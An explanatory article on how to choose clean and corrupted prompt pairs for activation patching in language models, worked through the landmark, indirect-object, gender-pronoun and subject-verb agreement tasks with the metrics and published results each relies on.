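# Designing Corrupted and Counterfactual Prompts for Activation Patching

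## What a pair of prompts does in a patching experiment

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given answer. The experimenter runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying a single state from the first run changes the second answer to "Paris", that state probably carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers use it mainly to narrow down which parts to study, since a model has thousands of parts and often only a small share matter for a given task.

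Every patching result is a comparison between two prompts, so it depends on the second prompt as well as on the model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested common variants of the method on the same tasks and found that changing only how they altered the second prompt could change which parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appeared important. A researcher who picks a pair carelessly may accurately measure something other than what they meant to study.

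### The parts that a patch can replace

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies between models. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-specialists run patches. The transformer turns each token into a long vector of numbers, called its embedding, and then processes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and Llama-3.1-405B has 126.

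At every layer the model holds one vector for each token position. The running vector at a position is the residual stream at that position, and each layer changes it by adding to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the step in simplified form, leaving out the normalisation that real models apply. In slightly different symbols it reads:

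$$h_t^{(k+1)} = h_t^{(k)} + A^{(k)}\big(h_1^{(k)}, \dots, h_t^{(k)}\big) + M^{(k)}\big(h_t^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(k)}$ is the residual stream at layer $k$ and position $t$. The first added term, $A$, comes from the layer's several attention heads. A head moves information between positions by reading from the residual streams at position $t$ and earlier positions and writing a result into the stream at $t$. The second term, $M$, comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. In a model that generates text from left to right, a causal mask prevents heads from reading later positions, which matters a good deal for prompt design.

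After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities of coming next. An activation is any intermediate value the model computes, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, or the output of one head or MLP. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task.

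### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda explain the basic experiment with prompts about two landmarks. The clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, is "The Eiffel Tower is in". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the experimenter records the output, here a preference for "Rome".
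3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one chosen activation with its stored value from the clean run.

The patched run is identical to the corrupted run up to the chosen layer. At that layer one vector changes, and every later layer computes its result from the altered state. Lincroft and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, after adding "the city of" to the end of both prompts. At layer 20, they replaced the residual stream at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the residual stream at "Tower". The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

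A single patch like this tests only one site on one pair of prompts, so it doesn't show whether other sites carry the same information. Researchers therefore run a patching sweep, in which they patch many layers, positions or components one at a time and plot the size of each effect.

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables, like the aspirin. They changed "nurse" to "man" in sentences such as "The nurse said that" and measured how much of the shift in the model's choice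 of pronoun passed through each component. Atticus Geiger and colleagues published a closely related technique, the interchange intervention, in the same year.

### Measuring the effect of a patch

The usual measure starts from the logit difference, which is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. For the landmarks this is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". It is high in the clean run and normally negative in the corrupted run. The patching effect places the patched run on the scale between them:

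$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The patch moves the logit difference by 0.5 − (−3.0) = 3.5, out of a total gap of 4.0 − (−3.0) = 7.0, so its effect is 3.5 / 7.0 = 0.5. A patch that did nothing would score 0, and one that fully restored the clean result would score 1. Scores fall outside this range when the output overshoots the clean result or moves away from it. Zhao treats such scores as a sign that the patched state interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation.

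The metric uses a difference of two logits, rather than the logit of "Paris" alone, because some components raise both candidate answers together, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, a component that promotes city names in general would add to "Paris" and "Rome" alike, and the subtraction cancels that effect. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, instead use the same ratio with the clean answer's logit alone. They call it faithfulness, a word that other researchers mostly reserve for tests of a whole circuit.

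The logit difference also has a weakness, because a patch that only damages the model can produce a substantial effect. If a patch destroys the model's ability to tell the two cities apart, "Paris" and "Rome" get equal logits and the difference is 0. With the invented numbers, the effect is then 3.0 / 7.0, or about 0.43, although the patch has supplied no information about the Eiffel Tower. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes the symmetric case, in which the difference runs from −x to x and such damage gives an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide recommends looking at the two logits separately. If "Rome" fell while "Paris" stayed the same, an effect of 0.5 is poor evidence that the patched state carries the tower's location.

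The ratio also needs a real gap in its denominator, which depends partly on choosing pairs that the model can handle. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) study models that judge whether an image and a question are safe together. They patch only pairs for which the model gives the right verdict on both members, which excludes pairs that get the same verdict twice and so have no change to trace.

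### Why a sweep finds only what differs

The formula implies the rule that governs prompt design, which is that patching an activation has zero effect if its value is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. The patch replaces a vector with an identical one, so everything downstream proceeds as it did in the corrupted run. The patched logit difference therefore equals the corrupted one, which makes the numerator, and so the effect, 0. This is true even if the model could not answer at all without the component. Changing the metric does not help because, as Zhang and Nanda note in passing, a head that the intervention leaves untouched does not show up on any metric.

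In a left-to-right model, patching has no effect at positions before the first changed token, at position $d$, because the activations there are identical in both prompts. The tokens before $d$ are the same, so their embeddings are the same. Each layer computes its output at a position only from that position and earlier ones, so the outputs before $d$ also match at every layer. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) calls patching at these positions pointless, and Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues leave them out of their sweeps of paired questions.

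After position $d$, the residual streams can differ even where the tokens are the same. For example, "is in" follows both landmarks, but attention heads can carry information forward from the changed name to these tokens from the first layer onwards. The distinction between words and internal states is clearest when the change is in an image. In one half of their dataset, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues keep the question fixed, for instance "Can I swim here now?", and swap the picture. The question's internal states can still differ because they draw on different pictures.

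This also determines the results at both ends of any sweep over the residual stream. Before the first layer, only the changed positions differ, so only patches there can have an effect. After the last layer, the model reads its answer from the final position, so only a patch there can matter. Between these ends, the experiment can show at which layers the information leaves the changed tokens and whether it stops at other positions on the way. In the safety study, which covered three models, patches at the changed word or image region worked in the earlier layers and patches at the final token worked in the later ones.

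Researchers patch between two closely matched prompts because the method misses everything the prompts share. Nanda describes a model as a mass of circuits, many of which are active on any one input. Some detect that the text is English, some assemble multi-token names, and some determine that the next word should be a name. Ablation, an older technique that sets an activation to zero, disrupts whichever of these circuits pass through that activation. Patching leaves the shared circuits alone, and the experimenter does not need to understand them first.

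The drawback is that the choice of pair determines what the experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe replacing activations with those from another input as deleting the information that varies between inputs and preserving what is constant. What a circuit must do to pass a test therefore depends partly on the replacement inputs. Wong and colleagues similarly write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

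The converse of the rule causes more trouble in practice. Any difference between the prompts can produce an effect, whether or not the experimenter intended the difference. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, but also in country, age and the form of their names. A component that represents "France" will take different values in the two runs, and patching it may well push the answer towards "Paris". The effect alone doesn't show whether that component represents the tower, the city or the country. Not every difference produces an effect, since the model may encode a building's age without using it here. In the safety study, generative image editing changed pixels outside the intended region in 46 of the 60 image pairs.

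### Three edits of one sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice with the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and three ways of altering it, each of which results in a different experiment.

One is to translate it: "Il Colosseo è dentro". The landmark and its location stay the same, so patching between the two versions locates where the model represents the language of the text. The components that look up where the Colosseum stands may do the same work in both runs, in which case they stay hidden. The metric has to follow the edit here. A comparison of "Rome" with "Paris" would hardly move between the two versions, whereas one between "Rome" and "Roma" would. (The translation also disturbs the matching of token positions, a practical problem in its own right.)

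Replacing the landmark, as in "The Louvre is in", shows which parts of the model process the building's identity and retrieve its location. Both prompts are in English and call for a place as the next word. A component that only detects that a location should come next has the same value in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

The third edit keeps the landmark and changes the request, pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this pair locates the part of the model that determines which attribute of the landmark it recalls. Because of the causal mask, activations at every position before the changed token are identical in the two runs, so a sweep returns zero at those positions, including "Colosseum". These zeros don't show that the landmark's name plays no part in the answer. In the Louvre experiment, the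 difference between the runs enters the model at the name.

Their other example pairs "Angela Merkel is the leader of", where the expected answer is "Germany", with "Joe Biden is the leader of", where it is "America". A sweep over this pair can find components that treat Merkel and Biden differently. It cannot find components that handle political leaders in general, or that represent only that the answer must be a country, because these behave alike in both runs. Finding the leadership component would require a second prompt that doesn't involve leadership, such as "Angela Merkel was born in". That pair hides whatever is specific to Merkel. It also changes the expected answer from a country to a town, so components that track the type of answer would appear too. Nanda advises using several kinds of pair and isolating one circuit at a time.

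### Ways of corrupting a prompt

Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for the same number of similar ones, so that either prompt could serve as the clean one. This produces a counterfactual prompt, which is a corrupted prompt that is ordinary text with its own right answer. A broader replacement swaps the key tokens for unrelated names or random words, which removes the original information without providing a matching alternative. Gaussian-noise corruption adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, so it doesn't require writing a second prompt, but it risks pushing the model off-distribution, into states unlike any that occurred in training. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) also uses misspelled words, along with dropout and distractor corruptions that change the number of tokens. Most pairs are answer-changing, including all the landmark swaps above, but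 an answer-preserving pair changes the wording or layout while keeping the same right answer.

With any of these, patches can run in either direction. Placing a clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Placing a corrupted activation in the clean run tests whether the behaviour persists without the original clean activation.

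## Indirect objects: which name to change

Predicting the indirect object of a sentence is one of the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads and described what most of them do. Although the model is tiny by current standards, the task is still useful for comparing corrupted prompts because researchers can check the results of a sweep against this fairly detailed account. Names appear in three places in the example, and the heads that a sweep finds depend heavily on which of them the researcher changes.

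### The task and the heads behind it

The indirect object, or IO, is the person who receives the bag, here Mary. John is the subject, and his name appears twice, first at S1 and then at S2. END is the last token of the prompt, the "to" after which the model must produce the IO's name.

The names come in two orders. In BABA prompts, such as the one above, the subject comes first, so the names run John, Mary, John and then the answer, Mary. In ABBA prompts the IO comes first: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". Mixing the two orders in one dataset prevents a model from succeeding by always copying the second name.

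Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Every filler was a single token, so each position plays the same role in every prompt from the same template. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any that appears twice, and giving the one left. The heads Wang and colleagues found do roughly this. In the table, a head "attends" to an earlier position when it draws most of its input from there, and 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

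| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after S1, record that the subject's name came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that this name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and send much the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, attend to S2 and steer the name movers away from the subject |
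| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attend to the IO and raise the logit of that name |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At END, lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The other 11 heads are three weaker versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads and eight backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found the backups when they disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The 26 heads alone reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, but the account has gaps, since a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

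### What each corruption changes

Changing a name in this sentence can alter who the IO is, whether the IO comes first or second, and whether any name repeats. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions and which of these properties a sweep would trace with each. The table below follows their list and adds a pair from Nanda's earlier write-up, which swaps the first two names and leaves S2 unchanged. The clean prompt is always "John and Mary … John", where the IO is Mary and comes second.

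| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | IO's name | IO's position | Repeated name | What a sweep can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | changes | changes | yes | Components that track the IO's name or its position, mixed together |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | changes | same | yes | Components that track the name |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | same | changes | yes | Components that track the position |
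| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | changes | same | yes | Places where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Alice | none | no clear IO | no clear IO | no | Components that depend on a name being repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | no clear IO | no clear IO | no | In principle, every component specific to the task |

Swapping S2, as in the first row, is a natural choice because it changes one token and reverses the answer. Nanda swept the residual stream with this pair. The relevant information was at S2 in early layers and at END in late layers. It moved directly from S2 to END during layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are.

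That result shows where the model holds information about the second subject, but not how the model uses it. Nanda describes an alternative mechanism that would produce the same result. One head could copy the subject's name to END, and later heads could then copy every earlier name except that one. The model would then deal with the repetition at END, whereas in the mechanism Wang and colleagues found, it detects the repetition at S2.

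The S2 swap also leaves the first clause the same in both prompts, so patching between them cannot show the effect of anything the model computes there. That includes the output of the previous-token heads at the token after S1, even if the model relies on it heavily. The pair also cannot isolate the model's detection of a repeated name, because a name repeats in both prompts.

Using a single pair of names introduces its own bias. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and Nanda found that one fixed term in the model raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", when the total logit difference is about 3. Running each pair twice, with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped the second time, and averaging the results cancels this term.

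A narrower version of the fourth row's corruption replaces only one person's name with a new one. "John and Alice … John" changes only the IO's name. "Alice and Mary … Alice" changes only the subject's name, and the answer is still "Mary". Comparing sweeps over these two pairs would help distinguish heads that represent the subject's name from heads that represent the IO's.

A researcher can remove the repetition by changing either occurrence of the repeated name. "John and Mary … Alice" leaves the first clause untouched, so, like the S2 swap, it misses components that work in that clause. Heimersheim and Nanda's other version, "Alice and Mary … John", changes S1, so a sweep can find those components.

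Wang and colleagues had behavioural evidence that repetition matters. When they inserted a sentence repeating the IO's name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses, GPT-2 small scored the subject above the IO on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. Neither their ordinary nor their corrupted prompts repeat the IO, and they note that their account of the heads does not cover prompts that do.

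### The ABC dataset

The last row of the table is what Wang and colleagues call the ABC dataset. It fills the three slots in the ordinary templates with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but leaves no single plausible IO. They used it to find the circuit by path patching, a variant of activation patching that sends a patched output only along chosen routes. They also used it to test the circuit, switching off a head by replacing its output with its average output over ABC prompts from the same template.

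Averaging over ordinary prompts would have removed too little, because every ordinary prompt contains a repeated name and the averaged output would still carry that information to later heads. Averaging within one template at a time also avoided blurring the grammatical information, since a given position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploration and broad ones for confirmation. A small change helps identify what one component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, the researcher has to vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, put corrupted values into every component outside it, and check that the behaviour persists. If the test prompts varied only the names, a circuit that lacked the components for position could still pass.

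The label "ABC" now covers two different datasets. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, keeps the first clause, including both candidate answers, and replaces only S2 with a third name. Nanda uses the label in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' version, neither candidate answer appears in the prompt, and the two runs differ from the first name onwards. Readers comparing circuits from two papers need to check which dataset each paper means.

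Mueller and colleagues also point out that such a replacement changes the task. If the corrupted prompt contains a random name, the circuit has to favour the right IO over that name, which isn't the same as producing the right IO.

The choice of names also limits which metrics will work. Zhang and Nanda found that with all three names replaced, the model gave the original IO an average probability of 0.0005. Negative name movers lower the IO's score, but its probability was already near zero, so a sweep scored by probability detected neither of the two negative heads. A sweep scored by logit difference could still find them. The problem is milder with the S2 swap, where the original IO retains a probability of 0.03 and a sweep scored by probability missed one of the two heads.

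### Changing S2, or changing S1 and the IO

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results depend on the choice of slot. Using 500 prompts, they patched the clean output of one head at a time into the corrupted run of GPT-2 small, at all positions. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

One experiment replaced S2 with the IO's name, giving "John and Mary … Mary". With logit difference as the metric, the sweep detected three of the four S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), the induction head 5.5, both negative name movers and one name mover (9.9). It missed both duplicate-token heads and the name movers 9.6 and 10.0. It also missed these two name movers when noise was added to S2 instead of a new name.

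In the other experiment they replaced S1 and the IO with two random names and left S2 unchanged, giving prompts like "Alice and Bob … John". The sweep now detected all three name movers and both negative name movers. No other heads passed the threshold, including the S-inhibition heads.

The likely reason is that "Mary" doesn't appear in the prompt "Alice and Bob … John". Patching in the clean output of an S-inhibition head restores a signal that directs the name movers' attention away from the subject, but they can't attend to "Mary" instead. At best they attend to "Bob", which does little to raise the score of "Mary" against "John". The clean output of a name mover, by contrast, already contains "Mary", so patching it in raises the right logit directly.

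With the S2 swap, both candidates are still in the first clause. Any name mover can supply "Mary" as long as the S-inhibition heads direct its attention there. A single S-inhibition head influences several name movers at once, whereas restoring one name mover recovers only that head's share of the answer. Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the S-inhibition heads together and found a patching effect of 1.04, a complete recovery.

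For a sweep to detect a restored signal, the signal must differ between the two prompts, and the corrupted prompt must also contain whatever the signal acts on. The S-inhibition heads very probably did differ between "John and Mary … John" and "Alice and Bob … John", because the second prompt has no repeated name for them to act on, but their effect was too small to detect.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found the same thing on a larger scale, using 1,000 pairs from the original ABC dataset and patching in both directions. When they restored clean outputs in the ABC run, name mover head 9.9 had the largest effect of any head, raising the logit difference by 2.58. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads had effects near zero.

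When they instead put ABC outputs into the clean run, all nine heads of those three classes ranked in the top 26, and the induction head 5.5 came second. Both candidate names are present in the clean run, so disrupting how the model detects the repeated name can make the name movers copy the wrong one. Head 9.9 dropped to twelfth place, with an effect of 0.29. Other heads also supply "Mary", and Nanda observed that when 9.9 is disabled, some later heads change their output in ways that compensate.

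Vaidvanathan and colleagues give the gap between the two directions a formula. Let $Y(p, q)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ with one head's output taken from prompt $q$, and let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one. In this notation the gap, which they call the interaction effect, is

$$\big[Y(x,x) - Y(x,x')\big] - \big[Y(x',x) - Y(x',x')\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from corrupting the head in the clean run, and the second is the gain from restoring it in the corrupted run. For head 9.9, the difference is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. They prove that the size of this difference is at most the product of how far the head's output moves between the prompts, how far everything that bypasses the head moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. Closely matched prompts keep the first two factors small.

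Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the rankings from the two patching directions had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 with ABC prompts. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with ABC prompts was 0.15. Direction therefore matters less with a narrow swap. With ABC prompts, a ranking from one direction alone may leave out whole classes of heads.

### A pair in which the answer stays the same

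The pairs tested so far either reverse the answer or remove it, but the pair in the third row of the corruption table keeps it the same. Activations from "Mary and John … John" are patched into the clean prompt, "John and Mary … John". Both prompts should end in "Mary", but the subject, John, first appears in second place in the source prompt and in first place in the clean one.

If a component carries the subject's name, its value is "John" in both prompts, so the patch changes nothing and the model still outputs "Mary". The same is true of a component that carries only the IO's name.

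Now suppose a component carries the subject's position. In the clean run, it signals that the subject is the first name. The patch changes this signal to indicate the second name, which is Mary in the clean prompt. The name movers therefore attend to John instead of Mary, and the model outputs "John".

The answer "John" is unusually informative because it is wrong for both prompts, so the patch cannot have simply copied the other prompt's answer, as it might have after an S2 swap. Damage to the model alone would also be unlikely to put "John" clearly ahead of "Mary".

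The usual patching effect does not work for such a pair. Both prompts favour "Mary" by a similar margin, so the effect's denominator is close to zero. The researcher has to instead report the raw logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", before and after the patch.

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment and several related ones on the S-inhibition heads. They built six datasets that combine the two possible positions of S1 with three choices of subject: the original subject, a random name, or the original IO. They then patched the heads' output from each dataset into ordinary prompts. The table gives the resulting logit difference for each dataset, with an example of a prompt that supplied the activations.

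| Subject in the source prompt | S1 in its original position | S1 in the other position |
|---|---|---|
| John, as in the clean prompt | 3.55 (John and Mary … John) | −0.99 (Mary and John … John) |
| A random name | 2.45 (Alice and Bob … Alice) | −1.96 (Bob and Alice … Alice) |
| Mary, the original IO | 1.77 (Mary and John … Mary) | −3.16 (John and Mary … Mary) |

The top right cell shows the answer-preserving pair. The logit difference falls from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favours "John", as the position hypothesis predicts, but less strongly than it had favoured "Mary". In the cell below, the source prompt has a random subject, so the heads no longer carry a signal against the name "John", and the logit difference falls further, to −1.96. The S-inhibition heads apparently carry both position and name information. The two conflict in the answer-preserving pair, which may explain why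 the preference for "John" is weaker there.

Wang and colleagues summarised all six results with one formula:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal matches the clean prompt and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original subject, 0 for a random name and −1 for the original IO. The mean error is about 7% of the baseline. Reversing the position changes the logit difference by about 4.6, and reversing the name changes it by about 2.0. An S2 swap reverses both and gives the −3.16 in the bottom right cell. That experiment alone would show a complete reversal, but not that position accounts for about 70% of it.

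Wang and colleagues used the same technique to trace the position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads with outputs from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The signal seems to concern relative position, meaning how far back from S2 the name first occurred. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference barely changed, at 3.57 against 3.56.

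These numbers may explain why two of the later results disagree. Zhang and Nanda detected induction head 5.5 with a swap, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that under their swap the ranking would leave all four induction heads, including 5.5, outside the top 26. Zhang and Nanda changed only S2, which moves the subject from first place to second. Exchanging John and Mary throughout the sentence would leave the subject in first place, so a head that signals only position would have the same output in both runs. If Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the names this way, we would expect both results.

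### How recent studies build their pairs

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the task, mostly with corruptions from the same short list. Mueller and colleagues provide eight for every prompt. They use their version of ABC to find circuits, and the three rearrangements of John and Mary to find causal variables, such as the position of the subject. These rearrangements change the position alone, the name alone, or both. In their tests, GPT-2 small gave the right name on 92% of prompts and the newer, much larger Llama-3.1 8B on 71%, so a researcher who keeps only the pairs a model gets right would discard more with Llama.

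*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes pairs that differ only in the two names, with their order held constant, so that any difference between the runs reflects the names' identities and not their positions. The control is clean, but according to Wang and colleagues' measurements, it also removes the larger of the two signals in the S-inhibition heads and almost everything that the duplicate-token and induction heads contribute. A low score for those heads on such pairs would therefore be weak evidence that they are unimportant to the task.

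*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) keeps the first clause and replaces S2 with a third name in both ABBA and BABA prompts. The method trains a small add-on to the model so that fewer connections are enough for the behaviour. Each connection it removes carries the value from the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one. On this task, the method found a circuit of 24 heads, 17 of which already had documented roles. A search without training needed 61 heads for similar accuracy.

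The choice of corruption probably makes some of those removals easy. The two prompts are identical up to S2, so a removed connection still delivers the correct values throughout the first clause. Connections that only process the first mention of each name can therefore be removed without hurting performance. Senthil Kumar calls the result a "sufficient subcircuit" of the published mechanism rather than a reconstruction of it, which seems right. Replacing all three names would be a harder test.

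*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) stays closer to the original design. It uses 15 families of templates in both name orders, and its corrupted prompts fill the same template with three distinct names. It replaces activations both with values from individual corrupted prompts and with averages over many of them.

Corruptions can also differ in ways unrelated to the mechanism. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the pattern of patching effects reveals which corruption produced it. It mainly compares replacing one name with a name from outside the prompt and swapping both names. These edits change how often each name occurs in different ways, and a classifier might tell them apart by those counts alone. The paper therefore adds a third corruption, which changes the subject of the second sentence and matches the swap in how often each name occurs.

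The two names used for scoring should also stay the same across the clean and corrupted prompts. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) pairs ABBA with BABA prompts and scores both by the logit of the clean prompt's IO minus that of the clean prompt's subject. If each prompt were scored with its own IO and subject, a model that answered both correctly would get similar positive scores, and a patch that turned one answer into the other would barely change the score.

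## Gender, grammatical number and years: changing one attribute

The name swaps in the previous section could simultaneously change a person's identity, their position in the sentence and whether a name is repeated. Simpler-looking edits, such as making a noun plural or changing a date, have the same problem because a single word usually affects several things that a model might compute.

### Professions and pronouns

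To study gender bias, Vig and colleagues filled 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The resulting prompts include "The nurse said that" and "The nurse was fired because", after which a pronoun is a likely next word. Every profession was a single token. The corrupted prompt replaces the profession with a word for a person of the opposite gender to the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman".

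They divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. In their example, after "The nurse said that", "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Changing "nurse" to "man" therefore makes the ratio about 94 times as high. They subtracted 1 from this factor and called the result the total effect. It averaged 112 in GPT-2 small and only 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so the model's sensitivity to the edit comes from training.

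To find the neurons responsible, they ran the model on the nurse prompt and set neurons at the profession word to their values from the "man" prompt. The effects were strongest in the embedding and the first hidden layer, with a smaller rise in the middle layers. This is partly a result of the design, since patching the whole embedding at the profession word is equivalent to replacing the word with "man".

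The swap also changes more than gender, because "nurse" names an occupation and "man" does not. The link between "nurse" and "she" is a stereotype, whereas being male is part of what "man" means. A neuron that represents hospitals would take different values in the two runs, and patching it could shift the pronoun if the model associates hospitals with women. Researchers studying bias may well want to find such a neuron, but the patching effect alone doesn't show whether it represents gender.

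In a variant, Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". This removes the occupation without supplying a gender. The total effect in GPT-2 small was 7.5. In GPT-2 medium, the effects of individual neurons were spread more evenly over the layers. The measure is ambiguous, though, because "they" can also refer to a group, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes".

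Their other main experiment kept the occupations and changed the pronoun. The prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The corrupted prompt ends in "he". Here they patched attention weights, which set how much each head draws from each earlier word. The important heads were in the middle layers, and patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

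The pronoun is the last token, so everything the model computes at earlier tokens is identical in both runs. The experiment can therefore show which heads connect the pronoun to one of the two people, but not where the model stores its association between nurses and women. The two studies differ in both the edit and the kind of component patched, and either difference could explain why they point to different layers. Their results therefore don't establish that the model processes gender first in early neurons and then in middle-layer heads.

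### A noun between subject and verb

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, so "The key to the cabinets" should continue with "is". The plural noun "cabinets" is closer to the verb, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun can wrongly predict "are". Linguists call a noun in this role an attractor.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 on six sentence structures. In some, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses". In others, adverbs or a phrase with an attractor come between them. The corrupted prompt changes only the subject's number, for example from "author" to "authors", which swaps the right and wrong verb forms. The researchers patched single neurons, following Vig and colleagues' method.

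When the verb came directly after the subject, the effects grew steadily towards the last layer. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom of the model and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpret these two patterns as evidence of two separate mechanisms for agreement.

The position of the patch may explain part of the contrast. Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the changed word. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, then in "The athlete" they patched the final position, from which the model predicts the verb. In "The kids gently", the model predicts the verb from "gently", so a patch at "kids" in the last layer can't affect the prediction. The layout of the prompt would then explain the fall to zero. It would not explain why XLNet, a model trained on reordered text, showed the fall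 in every structure, unless XLNet makes its prediction at a separate position.

They also tried attention heads but found no consistent pattern. A likely reason is that the verb agrees with its subject whether the subject is singular or plural, so a head that attends to the subject has similar attention weights in both runs but copies different information. By contrast, swapping "she" for "he" in the nurse and farmer sentence changes which person the last word should attend to. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the question of whether different constructions share the same heads as largely unexplored.

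In sentences with an attractor, changing the subject's number also changes whether the subject and attractor match. "The key to the cabinets" has a singular and a plural noun, while "The keys to the cabinets" has two plurals. With the subject's number held fixed, GPT-2 medium preferred the correct verb more strongly when the attractor had the same number. A neuron that shifts the model's choice of verb might therefore encode the subject's number or respond to a mismatch between the nouns.

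No choice of edit avoids this. The table shows every way of changing the two nouns in "The key to the cabinets".

| Corrupted prompt | Right verb | Subject's number | Attractor's number | Whether they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | are | changes | same | changes |
| The key to the cabinet | is | same | changes | changes |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | changes | changes | same |

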